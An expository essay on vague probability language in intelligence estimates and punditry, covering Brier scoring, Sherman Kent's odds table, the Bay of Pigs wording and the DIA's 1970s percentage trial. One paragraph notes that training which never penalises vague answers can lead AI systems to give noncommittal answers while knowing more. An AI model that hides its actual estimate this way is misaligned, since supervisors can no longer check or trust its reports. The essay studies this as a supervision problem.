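# Vague estimative language in intelligence analysis and punditry, and what it shows for AI supervision

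## What makes a forecast impossible to hold against its author

Estimative language is wording that conveys how likely something is, or how sure the author is, without stating a fact. Intelligence analysts depend on it when they tell governments what may happen abroad, and columnists, economists and television commentators use it just as freely. For example, an author who writes "The country may face serious unrest" can claim to have foreseen any riots that break out, or correctly reply that "may" never meant "will" if none do. *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting*, an article from the forecasting company Good Judgment Inc, describes pundits using "may" and "could" in this way. It repeats the psychologist Philip Tetlock's joke that he can confidently forecast that aliens may attack the Earth tomorrow.

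To check a forecast, a reader needs to know what event the author predicted, by what date, and how likely the author thought it was. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, complained that high-status pundits specify none of this, so they appear to risk being wrong without doing so. He contrasted this with forecasting tournaments, in which many people give numerical probabilities for well-defined outcomes with set dates, and the organisers score them on what happened.

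### The event, the deadline and the likelihood

A single vague sentence can make it hard to prove a forecaster wrong. In November 2010, 23 economists, fund managers and writers warned in an open letter to Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, that the central bank's large bond purchases "risk currency debasement and inflation". Econbrowser's *From 2010, Some Economists on the Conduct of Large Scale Asset Purchases* (2020) reprints the letter. Consumer prices rose only slowly over the next four years. Reporters for Bloomberg News' *Fed Critics Say '10 Letter Warning Inflation Still Right* (2014) then interviewed nine of the signatories, and all who commented stood by the letter.

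They defended the warning by relying on what its wording left open. Jim Grant, who publishes a newsletter on interest rates, said there was plenty of inflation on Wall Street, if not at the checkout counter. He could count share and bond prices because the warning had named no price index. The historian Niall Ferguson pointed to the word "risk" and the lack of a date, and argued that the risk still existed. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, remarked that clever forecasters "never give a number and a date", then predicted that core inflation would go above 2 percent but said he did not know when. US consumer price inflation passed 9 percent in 2022, nearly twelve years after the letter, but the warning is too vague to settle whether that counts.

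An undefined event is the gap that readers most easily overlook. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, quote a forecast for 2006 from Stratfor, a private intelligence company, according to which the crisis over Iran's nuclear programme would likely end with Tehran "backing down". Suppose the parties had negotiated a settlement. Iran might have backed down, or the other side might have, or everyone might have claimed success, and two people who agreed on every fact could still have disagreed about the forecast. A number does not repair this. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* points out that people have a feeling for what a 70 percent chance of rain means, yet are often unsure whether the figure refers to the share of the day, the share of the area or the chance of measurable rain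 at the weather station. (In the United States it is the last.)

Without a deadline, a forecaster can always say that the event will happen eventually. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) lists this among the classic defences of forecasters in trouble, along with the claim that the event almost happened. It adds that a prediction that begins "all else equal" is hard to refute, because all else never stays equal outside a laboratory and the forecaster can blame whatever changed. A deadline rules out the "eventually" defence but is less effective against the "almost" defence, since a forecaster can concede that the event did not happen by the date and still insist that the reasoning was sound.

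Tetlock and colleagues note that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, depending on context. Even people who jointly approve a phrase may understand it differently, as the CIA analyst Sherman Kent discovered in 1951. Vague wording may also mislead the author. Lehner and colleagues expect forecasters to remember "a fair chance" as having meant a low probability if the event did not occur and a high one if it did. They infer this from research on hindsight and did not test it, but if they are right, an author can escape blame without being dishonest and learn nothing from the forecast.

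### Resolution criteria

To be checkable, the sentence about unrest would have to read something like "There is a 60 percent chance that at least 50 people will die in political protests in the country before 31 December, according to [a named count of such deaths]." Everything in that sentence except the 60 percent is part of the resolution criteria, the rules set in advance for deciding whether the event happened by the deadline.

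The more precise wording would exclude a general strike that closed every port but killed nobody, though the author may well have had such an event in mind. Professional forecasters made this objection vigorously to Lehner and colleagues, saying that demands for clarity severely limited their ability to express what they meant. "Backing down" conveys that a government accepts less than it said it wanted, which a list of treaty clauses might miss.

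Organisers of forecasting tournaments word questions narrowly so that forecasts can be scored, and accept that this leaves some events out. One question, listed by Moore, Swift and colleagues, was whether the Six-Party talks between North Korea, the United States, China and three other countries would "formally resume in 2011". The word "formally" excludes a quiet meeting between diplomats, and the year sets a deadline.

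Even careful forecasters will sometimes accidentally make forecasts that can't be scored, because it is hard to write questions that can be settled objectively and the necessary data may be unavailable. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds criteria to "proto-questions", whose general thrust is clear but which nobody could settle objectively. Of 14,073 questions refined this way, 1,499 passed the system's filters for quality, ambiguity, resolvability and duplication. An expert checked 100 of those by hand and found three that still had no valid answer because the data they relied on were unavailable; a US government shutdown had stopped the collection of one dataset. On Metaculus, a forecasting site with human-written questions, about 8 percent of questions have historically been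 annulled.

### The Brier score

Once the event, the date and the probability are fixed, arithmetic can take over. The usual measure is the Brier score: the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over forecasts. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so for N forecasts

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

where f is each forecast and o its outcome. Lower is better. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, take the example of a forecaster who sees a 60 percent chance that Bashar al-Assad will lose the presidency of Syria by the end of 2018. If he loses it, the score is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If he stays, it is (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36. He stayed. Somebody who answers 50 percent to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens, and University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* aptly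 names this person the perpetual fence-sitter.

Some tournament papers use the original version of the Brier score, which runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. It adds the squared error for "the event happens" to the squared error for "the event does not happen". For yes-or-no questions, the result is always exactly double the score on the 0-to-1 scale. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a 75 percent forecast that comes true, which scores 0.125 instead of 0.0625. A 50 percent forecast scores 0.50 instead of 0.25.

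The squaring has a purpose. At the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason for "hedging" or "playing the system", by which he meant choosing a forecast for its effect on the score and not because they believed it. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but reports f. The score she should expect is

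p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

She cannot change the first term on the right. The second is zero only if she reports what she believes. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. A forecaster who believes 60 percent and reports it expects a score of 0.24. If she reports 90 percent instead, she expects 0.33, and if she reports 50 percent, she expects 0.25. For a forecaster who believes 90 percent, reporting 50 percent worsens the expected score much more, from 0.09 to 0.25. The penalty for reporting 50 percent therefore grows with how much the forecaster knows, provided that she cares about her average score. A forecast in words alone gets no score, so she faces no such penalty for hiding what she knows behind vague wording.

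Calibration is a narrower test, which compares stated probabilities with how often such events occur. American weather forecasters do well on it. When they give a 70 percent chance of rain, it rains about 70 percent of the time. But good calibration does not require much knowledge. In Brier's example of ten forecasts, it rained on three of the occasions. Somebody who had said 30 percent every time would have been perfectly calibrated without distinguishing wet days from dry ones. That person would score 0.42 on Brier's scale, which runs from 0 (best) to 2, while the forecasts in his table, which did separate the days, score 0.19. Someone who wants to avoid exposure can therefore stay close to the long-run average and look well calibrated, but the Brier score will show how little information the forecasts contained.

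### One forecast and many

A single probability is still hard to hold against its author. Issues in Science and Technology calls any figure other than 0 or 100 percent "something of a hedge", because one outcome cannot refute it. A forecaster who gave unrest a 60 percent chance and saw none can truthfully say that she gave calm a 40 percent chance. Critics sometimes forget this. Wharton's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* recalls that the journalist David Leonhardt called a forecast "wrong" because a law survived a challenge, although the forecast had given it a 25 percent chance of surviving.

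The excuse becomes less plausible as forecasts accumulate. Suppose someone repeatedly gives a 70 percent chance to events whose real chance is 60 percent. Over ten such events, seven or more will occur about 38 percent of the time by luck, and the record will look fine. Over a hundred events, seventy or more will occur only about one time in forty. Bosse and colleagues likewise argue that, with AI forecasters, telling a good 70 percent forecast from a poor 60 percent one takes outcomes across many questions.

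The calculation assumes that the events are independent, but political events often are not. Ten forecasts about one war may all fail for the same reason. Friedman and colleagues had 888,328 forecasts, but these concerned only 380 questions, and they cautiously treated the question as their unit of analysis. A columnist who publishes a few forecasts a year would need a long career to build a record of that size, even if every forecast included a number and a date.

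### Honest imprecision and noncommittal answers

A vague sentence can't be scored, whatever its author knew or intended. An author who knows no more than the words convey is being honestly imprecise. That is very different from giving a noncommittal answer, where the author believes something more definite and leaves it out so that little could count against the answer.

The US intelligence agencies' 2007 joint estimate on Iraq included a text box explaining that analysts wrote "may be" when they could not assess the likelihood, generally because information was missing, sketchy or fragmented. Under that convention, "the country may face serious unrest" is a useful admission of ignorance. The same sentence would be noncommittal if the analyst privately put the chance at 80 percent.

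Experts often have respectable reasons for being imprecise. Some think a number would claim more rigour than their evidence supports, and some were never taught how to produce one. Others fear that the people they advise will reward bravado or waffling over candour, which is closer to self-protection. Cliff Asness, a fund manager who signed the letter to Bernanke, defended it in RealClearMarkets' *The Inflation Imputation* (2014). He argued that the signatories had warned of a risk, not made a prediction, and that someone who thinks an earthquake is ten times likelier than usual should warn people even if the chance remains small. This seems right, but Asness also accepted half the blame, because by writing the letter the signatories had shown that they rated the risk higher than others did. How much blame they deserve depends on how likely they thought high inflation was, and they never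 gave a figure. Four years without it are weak evidence against a warning that put the risk at 10 percent, but much stronger evidence against one that put it at 80 percent.

Holtz-Eakin's remark about clever forecasters does not settle why he signed either. It shows that he understood how leaving out a number and a date protects a forecaster, but not that he sought that protection.

Sometimes a record survives of the probability that forecasters had in mind when they chose a vague phrase. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff assessed a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs and overthrow Fidel Castro. Friedman and colleagues recount that the Chiefs agreed among themselves on a chance of success of about 30 percent, but wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", which he read as favourable. The phrase plainly left out information the Chiefs had. But Brigadier General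 David Gray, who wrote the report, later maintained that he and his colleagues had expected readers to take it as "not too good". If his recollection is accurate, he misjudged his reader and was not trying to protect himself. Proof that an author knew more than the words conveyed therefore doesn't establish the motive. Evidence of motive has to come from drafts, from what the author stood to lose, or from experiments that test whether the wording changes with the penalty for error.

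Vague answers are also a problem for AI supervision, meaning the grading, training signals and checks that people or other models use to judge an AI system's answers. Training that never penalizes vague answers can make them more common, even when the system could have been more precise. Brier scores can reveal this once outcomes are known. For questions whose outcomes never become known, supervisors need substitutes such as consistency checks, which test whether a model's answers to related questions agree.

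## Sherman Kent's odds table and the trial of percentages, 1951 to 1979

In March 1951 the American intelligence agencies tried to judge whether the Soviet Union and its allies would invade Yugoslavia that year. Yugoslavia's communist leader, Tito, had broken with Stalin three years earlier, and the Soviet satellites were making military preparations. Their paper, NIE 29-51, was a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the agencies' formal joint assessment of a major question. NIE 29-51 said that the agencies could not determine which course the Kremlin was likely to take, but concluded that "an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 should be considered a serious possibility".

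Sherman Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, the CIA panel that had settled the near-final text. A few days after the estimate appeared, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the Board had meant by "serious possibility". Kent said his own were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent (1964) recounts the exchange in *Words of Estimative Probability*, an essay for the CIA's classified in-house journal.

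Kent then asked the rest of the Board what odds they had in mind. Each member gave a somewhat different figure, ranging from about 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20. This troubled Kent and his colleague Max Foster, a lawyer, more than the misunderstanding with the State Department did. The estimate was the twenty-ninth in a series that had begun about five months before, and they wondered whether the Board had been agreeing on wording all that time without agreeing on what it meant.

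Kent is the only source for these conversations, and he wrote them down thirteen years later. Some members may have had no figure in mind until he asked for one. But the episode still illustrates well what vague wording can hide. The sentence that both men approved can't be scored, whereas a 20 percent forecast would have had a Brier score of 0.04 and an 80 percent forecast 0.64, since the invasion never came.

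### A table with five odds

Kent and Foster decided to assign numbers to common words for probability. They first collected eleven expressions and attached odds to each, which Kent admitted was the wrong way to start. Intelligence evidence could not support such fine distinctions, and no reader would have inferred them from the words. They then started with the numbers and kept only five grades between certainty and impossibility. The last column in the table below is derived from Kent's margins.

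| Expression | Probability | Margin | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 100% | none | 100% |
| Almost certain | 93% | give or take about 6 points | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | give or take about 12 points | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | give or take about 10 points | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | give or take about 10 points | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | give or take about 5 points | 2–12% |
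| Impossibility | 0% | none | 0% |

The ranges leave gaps, so an analyst who put the chance of a coup at 15 percent would have had no word for it. The table is also lopsided, since "probable" is 25 points below certainty while "probably not" is 30 points above impossibility.

Kent did not quite keep to his table. In a note to readers, he explained that "unlikely", which he listed as a synonym for "probably not", meant odds of about three to one against, or a 25 percent chance. That is within the table's band for the term, but the table's main figure is 30 percent. He wrote the note to stop readers from taking "unlikely" to mean "no". If analysts wrote that Castro was unlikely to try to shoot down an American U-2 spy plane before November 1965, Kent wanted officials to understand that there was around a 25 percent chance that he would try.

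Kent doubted that they would always understand it. In a footnote, he considered an analyst who wants to warn of a 30 percent chance of something important. The table prescribes "improbable" or "unlikely", and Kent conceded that either word would probably sound much more negative than the analyst intended. He advised using a few more words to get around the problem.

In another footnote, Kent discussed doubled expressions such as "we believe it is likely". He counted both "we believe" and "likely" as synonyms for "probable", which he put at 75 percent. A reader who took the phrase literally would multiply the two, and 0.75 × 0.75 is about 0.56, which turns odds of 3 to 1 into odds worse than 3 to 2. Kent thought this ridiculous. He observed that writers add "we believe" out of modesty, not to change the odds, and he would have ruled that "likely" alone expressed the odds.

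### Why "possible" had to stand alone

Kent's first rule was that nobody should modify the word "possible". He wanted to reserve it for matters that were too important to leave out but for which analysts had no basis for giving odds. His example was a new foreign airfield in a reconnaissance photograph. The owners could easily lengthen its runways to take strategic bombers, but they might not have decided whether to do so, in which case a spy would have no decision to discover. An analyst could write that it was possible they would lengthen the runways, meaning only that this was neither certain nor out of the question, and hope the reader would make contingency plans.

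Kent contrasted this with a race track, where any of ten horses may possibly win, "even the one with three legs", but a bettor can see the legs and should quote odds. Adding "serious" or "distinct" to "possibility" blurs the two cases, because "possibility" signals that no odds can be given, while the adjective implies that they are high. NIE 29-51 was an acute example, because it disclaimed any ability to say what the Kremlin was likely to do and then hinted at an answer in the same sentence.

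The Board members had odds in mind, at least after Kent asked for them. Under his rules, the member at 20 percent would have had to argue for "probably not" and the member at 80 percent for "probable", so they would have discovered their disagreement before they issued the paper. That seems a better argument for the table than any help it might have given readers.

The rule had weaknesses. In ordinary speech, as Kent acknowledged, "possible" often means a low probability, below 40, 30 or 20 percent. A reader who had never heard of the rule could not tell which sense an analyst intended. Kent also warned that too many trivial "possibles" would dull the reader's attention. More seriously, he relied on analysts to use the bare word honestly, but an analyst who had a view could avoid stating it by writing "possible" just as easily as by writing "serious possibility".

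Estimators were under some pressure not to admit ignorance in plainer terms. Kent wrote that, by convention, they could not say something was impossible to estimate. If they tried, officials asked what they were paid for, or threatened to take the question to people who knew even less.

### Poets and mathematicians

Kent called his own side "mathematicians" and the colleagues who resisted him "poets", and he admitted that he meant "poets" as an insult. The poets believed that a writer on human affairs can convey only a general sense. One of them told Kent that he was not a mathematician but more like the sociologists, who use artificial definitions to give language "a bogus precision".

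The poets particularly wanted to keep phrases such as "may well" and "distinctly possible". Kent imagined an analyst writing that Khrushchev "may well" have been thinking of some particular thing, and asked what would be lost if an editor struck out "well". He answered that the sentence would lose a suggestion of odds. The writer lacks the evidence for "probably", so he hints at it and manages to "say something without saying it". The poets replied by inviting Kent to write something without fudging.

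Their best argument was that probably as many poets read estimates as write them. A carefully chosen "probable" is wasted on someone who reads for the general feel, while a writer who aims only to convey that feel may succeed. Kent accepted this but added, "I am not reconciled; I deplore it."

The argument is strong against a private code of words, which works only for readers who have learned it. It is weaker against printing the number itself, because readers can understand "75 percent" without a glossary. Kent urged analysts to discuss each key judgment in terms of odds, but then to choose a word from one of the five grades rather than print the number.

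Kent never got the table adopted for the National Intelligence Estimates. Some people hung copies on their office walls, a retired general printed a version in a textbook, and a few enthusiasts wanted it inside the back cover of every estimate. But some important people never looked at it, and many others laughed at it. After Foster's early departure, Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary and began badgering colleagues one at a time, which he came to think was the only method that might work.

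Kent's table also faced practical obstacles. Nobody could have written readable prose with only five expressions, so Kent allowed synonyms, and they multiplied. As he remembered it, "we believe" came in through General Walter Bedell Smith, the director of central intelligence. No drafter was in a position to tell Smith, or his successor Allen Dulles, that the revision he had scribbled on yellow paper broke the rules. The mathematicians also disagreed among themselves. Military attachés graded reports on a scale with "possibly true" in the middle. Photo-interpreters wrote "possible" where Kent would have written "probable", and "probable" where he would have written "almost certain".

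Kent also wrote that analysts facing a difficult but not impossible estimate looked "consciously or subconsciously" for an expression that seemed definite but absolved them of responsibility. He counted "serious possibility" among these expressions, along with "apparently", "suggests" and "reportedly". His charge deserves some weight because he had supervised estimates for more than a decade and included himself in it. But he cited no draft that grew vaguer as the stakes rose, and his own best story suggests inattention more than evasion. The Board members of 1951 apparently told him their odds without resistance, and the discovery that those odds differed came as a shock.

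### What 303 officials thought the words meant

A survey in the same issue of the journal allows a partial check on the table. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark (1964) reported the answers of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers from the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. For each of 41 expressions, respondents chose a probability from 0 to 100 in steps of ten or marked it "Not Applicable". Wark declared a consensus when at least 70 percent of answers fell within ten points of the most frequent one.

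The table below compares some of his results with Kent's figures. The percentage in brackets is the share of respondents whose answers were within ten points of the most common answer.

| Expression | Kent | Analysts | Policy officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 93 | 90 (99%) | 90 (94%) |
| Probably | 75 | 75 (90%) | 70 (86%) |
| Believe | 75 | 70 (55%) | 70 (54%) |
| Probably not | 30 | 20 (85%) | 20 (76%) |
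| Unlikely | 30, or 25 in his note | 20 (80%) | 20 (79%) |
| Possibly | no odds | 50 (53%) | 50 (51%) |
| Serious possibility | forbidden | 60 (49%) | 70 (55%) |

Kent's odds for "almost certainly" and "probably" were close to what his readers understood. As he had feared in his footnote, they took "unlikely" and "probably not" to mean lower odds than he did. "We believe", his approved synonym for "probable", had no settled meaning. Neither did "serious possibility", for which the analysts' answers clustered around two separate values. Wark concluded that policy officers consistently assigned lower probabilities than analysts, but for "serious possibility" the officers' most frequent answer was ten points higher. In 1951, by contrast, the State Department had read the phrase as less likely than Kent did.

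The figure of 50 for "possibly" is ambiguous because Wark recorded the midpoint when respondents marked a range. Somebody who followed Kent and thought that "possible" covered anything from 10 to 90 percent was counted as a 50, as was somebody who thought it meant an even chance.

The survey was informal, and Wark could not rule out collusion within offices. Only one of the 303 respondents rejected numbers for every expression, but Wark suspected that many people who disliked the idea had thrown the questionnaire away. The consensus he found was also fairly loose, since two officials could be twenty points apart on "probably" and still count as agreeing. To test whether context changed the answers, Wark used seventeen sentences from real intelligence documents with the names altered. The most frequent readings stayed within ten points of those for the words alone. Psychologists later studied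 the same question with better controls.

### "A fair chance" in 1961

The Joint Chiefs of Staff had described the plan to overthrow Fidel Castro as having "a fair chance", a phrase that was neither among Kent's synonyms nor on Wark's list. The Chiefs had privately agreed on odds of about 30 percent, but President Kennedy took the phrase as encouragement, and the landing at the Bay of Pigs ended in disaster. The surviving papers show that the episode was more complicated than this summary suggests.

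On 3 February 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent Defense Secretary Robert McNamara their evaluation of an earlier version of the CIA's plan, for a landing near the city of Trinidad, about 100 miles east of the Bay of Pigs. They gave a "favorable assessment" of the likelihood of initial military success but warned that ultimate success would depend on a sizeable popular uprising or substantial follow-on forces. Without either, they said, the Cuban army could eventually destroy the beachhead. They based their view of the exiles' fighting quality on second- and third-hand reports. They listed sixteen other conclusions before writing that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success", and they put no number on that chance.

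An annex gives some idea of how strong the staff meant "fair" to be. In it they wrote that the exiles "should be able to" get ashore and, if driven out, carry on as guerrillas. They gave the exiles "a fair chance" of holding the beachhead long enough to install a provisional government and set off uprisings, but wrote that success in this could not "be definitely assured". A reader who compared the two judgments could have seen that "fair" was the weaker one, but not that it meant 30 percent.

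Bates and Rosenbloom (1998), in *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs*, a teaching case for Harvard's Kennedy School, attribute the mild tone to how the Chiefs saw their role. A committee under Brigadier General David Gray had studied the plan and given the Chiefs a somewhat pessimistic evaluation, which they muted in their final report. The Chiefs saw themselves as briefing officers and thought it impertinent to volunteer criticism of a CIA operation. Kennedy's new staff did not know of this custom and took the absence of criticism for support. On 8 February, only five days after the evaluation, the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy told Kennedy in a memo reproduced by the A-Mark Foundation that the Defense Department and the CIA "now feel quite enthusiastic" about the invasion.

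The 30 percent figure and Gray's defence of the wording both come from a history that Peter Wyden published in 1979. Gray had expected readers to take the wording to mean "not too good", but in 1977 he was "still severely troubled" by his failure to insist on figures, according to Wyden, whom Friedman and colleagues quote. Kennedy resented that his military advisers had not expressed their doubts more clearly.

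Stating the odds as a number probably would not have been enough. Officers who inspected the exiles' training camp later in February put the odds against surprising Castro at about 85 to 15 and reported that the effort would fail without surprise. The Chiefs had that figure, but according to Bates and Rosenbloom they still told the president that the plan "could be expected to achieve initial success". Kennedy then had the landing site moved. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, a guide to the published documents, records that the Chiefs preferred Trinidad to the Bay of Pigs but called the new site feasible, and that a presidential study group later found they had given an impression of approval despite their reservations. By this account, a confident telegram from a Marine colonel four days before the landing largely settled Kennedy's remaining doubts. The phrase "a fair chance"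 misled him, but it was only one of several things that encouraged him to go ahead.

### An attempt to keep score

The CIA's estimators continued to express likelihood in words, and they found that they could not measure how accurate their forecasts were. Smith (1969), in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, describes an attempt to calculate how often they were right. Abbot Smith, who had succeeded Kent as head of the Office of National Estimates, reckoned that the office's 1,200 to 1,500 papers held at least 25,000 judgments. Most were too easy to be worth counting. Many others could not be checked, either because the facts never came out or because the judgment depended on a condition that was never met.

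The wording also made estimates hard to score. When an estimate called something "possible" and it happened, Smith had to mark the estimate correct, though a very large number of things are possible. When an estimate called something "probable" and it did not happen, he considered marking it 60 percent wrong, because he took "probable" to mean about a 60 percent chance. Smith, who had inherited Kent's office, presented his definitions as a simplified version of Kent's, but he had this number wrong. Kent's figure was 75 percent, with a lower limit of 63.

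Smith thought that none of this mattered much to senior readers, who ignored qualifiers anyway. If analysts wrote "probably" and the event did not happen, these readers denounced them as completely wrong. His saddest example was the estimate of 19 September 1962 on whether the Soviet Union would put offensive missiles in Cuba. The estimate discussed the question at length but never said that the Soviets would "probably" not do it. Robert Kennedy nevertheless remembered it as having ruled the missiles out "without reservation". Smith admitted that the text as a whole left the same impression. He wished the analysts had called the deployment improbable outright, since their labored wording had not protected them and they "might as well have been killed for a sheep as a lamb".

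### The customers ask for numbers

In the 1970s the pressure came from the people who received the reports. In November 1971 President Nixon ordered the agencies to improve their product. He also set up a National Security Council committee through which officials could complain about it. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) and *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* (Marchio, 2026) use declassified memos and interviews with some of those involved to reconstruct what followed.

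Andrew Marshall, an aide to Henry Kissinger, told the intelligence agencies in June 1973 that their methods of conveying uncertainty were unsatisfactory, and enclosed a RAND Corporation paper on quantitative alternatives. A member of the intelligence staff replied that people had been discussing the matter for more than ten years, with results "not thus far impressive". In December Albert Hall, the assistant secretary of defense for intelligence, asked for better figures on the uncertainty in estimates of Soviet missiles' payload and accuracy. William Colby, then director of central intelligence, promised experiments. When the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, offered to chair a group on the subject, Colby preferred not to set up a new group.

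Robert Ellsworth, who became deputy secretary of defense, was the most persistent critic. In May 1975 his subordinate Anthony Cordesman sent the intelligence staff a list of faults. Authors too often buried the limits of their evidence in footnotes, failed to distinguish conclusions based on intelligence from those that merely seemed reasonable, and gave single figures where they should have given ranges. Ellsworth and Cordesman wanted to know how likely the analysts thought an event was and how far to trust the information behind that judgment.

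The request was easier to meet for missiles than for politics. In July, Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, who ran the intelligence staff, reported that his briefings on arms control and warning had met only "30-40 percent" of the request, by the customers' own estimate, and asked the CIA for help with political judgments. In the CIA's reply, *Stating Uncertainties in Intelligence Estimates* (1975), Lewis Lapham wrote that Kent had made heroic efforts but was "not entirely successful", and that another review of the problem would be "a pretty sterile exercise". He proposed new forecasting techniques, including Bayesian analysis, in which analysts state numerical probabilities and revise them by a fixed rule as evidence arrives.

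By then the DIA had gone further than the CIA. Its director, Lieutenant General Daniel Graham, who had worked under Kent, printed a version of Kent's table inside the cover of the agency's estimates. Kent later called his military colleagues the most willing followers of his vocabulary. In a copy from September 1975, the bands meet without gaps, with "probable" running from 60 to 90 percent and "improbable" from 10 to 40. The DIA also assigned "may" and "might" to the lower ranges of likelihood, although Kent had cared about treating them as synonyms for "possible", with no odds attached.

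### Percentages and letters, 1976

In January 1976 the DIA began putting numbers into the text itself. Wilson, who became the agency's director that May, credited Graham with the idea. Both were frustrated with the usual estimative terms and thought that if weather forecasters could give numbers, analysts should be able to as well. Marchio considers Ellsworth's criticism the most immediate cause of the change.

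Analysts marked judgments with a percentage and a letter in selected Defense Intelligence Notices, a line of current reporting, and in some longer appraisals and estimates. The percentage was the probability that the judgment was valid. The letter showed the analyst's confidence in the source material, with A for high, B for medium and C for low. For example, "70 percent, C" meant that the analyst thought the judgment was probably right but had low confidence in the sources. The letters were an early form of what the agencies now call a confidence level, a rating of how good the basis for a judgment is.

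When the trial ended, the DIA asked 750 readers of the notices for their opinion and received 128 replies, or 17 percent. A majority favoured the percentages. They said the numbers increased their confidence in the information and in the DIA's judgment, and made briefings based on the material more credible. The letters met with "little enthusiasm". The respondents found expressions of uncertainty most useful in current reporting, somewhat less useful in estimates and least useful in basic reference material.

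This is weak support, because five readers in six did not answer and those who did were reporting how the numbers made them feel. A percentage can raise a reader's confidence even when it is poorly calibrated. To check calibration, the DIA would have had to compare its percentages with events, as weather forecasters, from whom it had borrowed the practice, routinely do to make theirs trustworthy. Don Mathis, an analyst who wrote some of the notices, told Marchio that the agency did not track accuracy consistently.

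The agency nevertheless acted on the survey. From July 1976 its analysts dropped the letters and gave a percentage for every major judgment and projection in the notices. The DIA planned similar trials in its estimates and in some of its reports on the strength and organisation of foreign forces. It commissioned training in the assessment of uncertainty, and by early 1979, according to Marchio, 210 students had completed a course in statistics for analysts and managers, including 134 from the DIA and 44 from the CIA. One of the CIA graduates found no support in his office for applying anything from the course to political analysis.

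### Why the practice lapsed

The percentages continued until at least August 1977 and probably for about two years after that. Marchio found no document that explains why they stopped, so any account of the causes is partly guesswork.

He gives most weight to the departure of the sponsors. The National Security Council committee disappeared in 1976, Ellsworth left in January 1977, and Wilson retired that August. Wilson's successor, Lieutenant General Eugene Tighe, had been acting director when the trial began, but he had earlier doubted that explicit statements of uncertainty "could be done or would be useful". This sequence fits his explanation, but if the practice lasted until 1979, it continued for some time under a director who had doubted its value.

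Not all customers shared Ellsworth's interest. A CIA study of April 1977, based on interviews with 97 producers and consumers of intelligence, found little concern about words such as "probably" and "likely", though its author accepted that the words meant different things to different people. No one interviewed mentioned the numerical experiments as an example to follow. But the study was about the national estimates, whereas the DIA had run its trial in its own publications. In a survey that the Office of Management and Budget published in May 1978, staff in the defense secretary's international security office singled out the DIA's "quantitative confidence statements" for praise.

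Some analysts objected that a percentage could suggest more precision than the data, or a mere "hunch" about the future, justified. Mathis said that the numbers "did not always work well" and blamed insufficient training and the lack of tracking. But Vice Admiral W. D. Robertson, who oversaw the DIA's production, thought that even simple numbers made analysts consider alternatives and their relative likelihoods. By then the agencies also had other worries, including congressional investigations of past abuses, budget cuts, and crises in Iran and Afghanistan.

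None of the objections Marchio records is about blame. An analyst who feared being shown to be wrong might well have complained of false precision instead, since that complaint is more respectable. The trial provides no way to tell, because nobody consistently checked the percentages against events, so an analyst risked little by giving one.

The national estimates remained mostly verbal. In December 1982 one of the senior officers who oversaw them sent a copy of Kent's essay to the chairman of the National Intelligence Council, which had taken over their production. His covering note said that the poets seemed to have "returned to the ascendancy" over the mathematicians. He cited a DIA publication as an exception and concluded from it that quantification "remains a popular art".

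## What readers take probability words to mean

The psychologists Lichtenstein and Newman (1967) put Wark's question to people outside the intelligence agencies, asking 188 of them what probability each of 41 words and phrases conveyed. The answers were reasonably consistent, but the probabilities given for opposite phrases did not always add up to 100 percent. "Quite likely" was rated at 79 percent and "quite unlikely" at 11 percent, rather than 21.

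In the 1970s, intelligence analysts at NATO tested 23 officers, from squadron leader to lieutenant general, who regularly read intelligence reports. The officers read sentences that differed only in the qualifier, such as "It is highly likely that the Soviets will invade Czechoslovakia", and gave each a probability as a percentage. They largely agreed about "better than even" but differed enormously about most other phrases. They knew Kent's odds table, but their answers did not follow it.

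People who write an estimate together can also disagree about what it means. One analyst of the period had written that a ceasefire was holding but "could be broken within a week". When asked for a number, he said 30 percent, while a colleague who had helped him prepare the sentence said 80 percent. They had thought they agreed, as the Board members had in 1951.

People can disagree about whether a word as common as "likely" means a probability above 0.5. In a study the psychologist Ruth Beyth-Marom published in 1982, people translated verbal expressions into numbers. According to Lehner and colleagues, their answers for "likely" ran from 0.3 to 0.8.

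### Stable averages, scattered readers

The average meanings people give to probability words vary much less than their individual answers. In *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (1990), Mosteller and Youtz compared the average meanings of 52 expressions across 20 studies, mainly of students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the averages varied only modestly, even though the studies differed in instructions, question formats and context. They thought this might make the expressions suitable for an official vocabulary, except for "possible", which had distinctly different meanings for different people.

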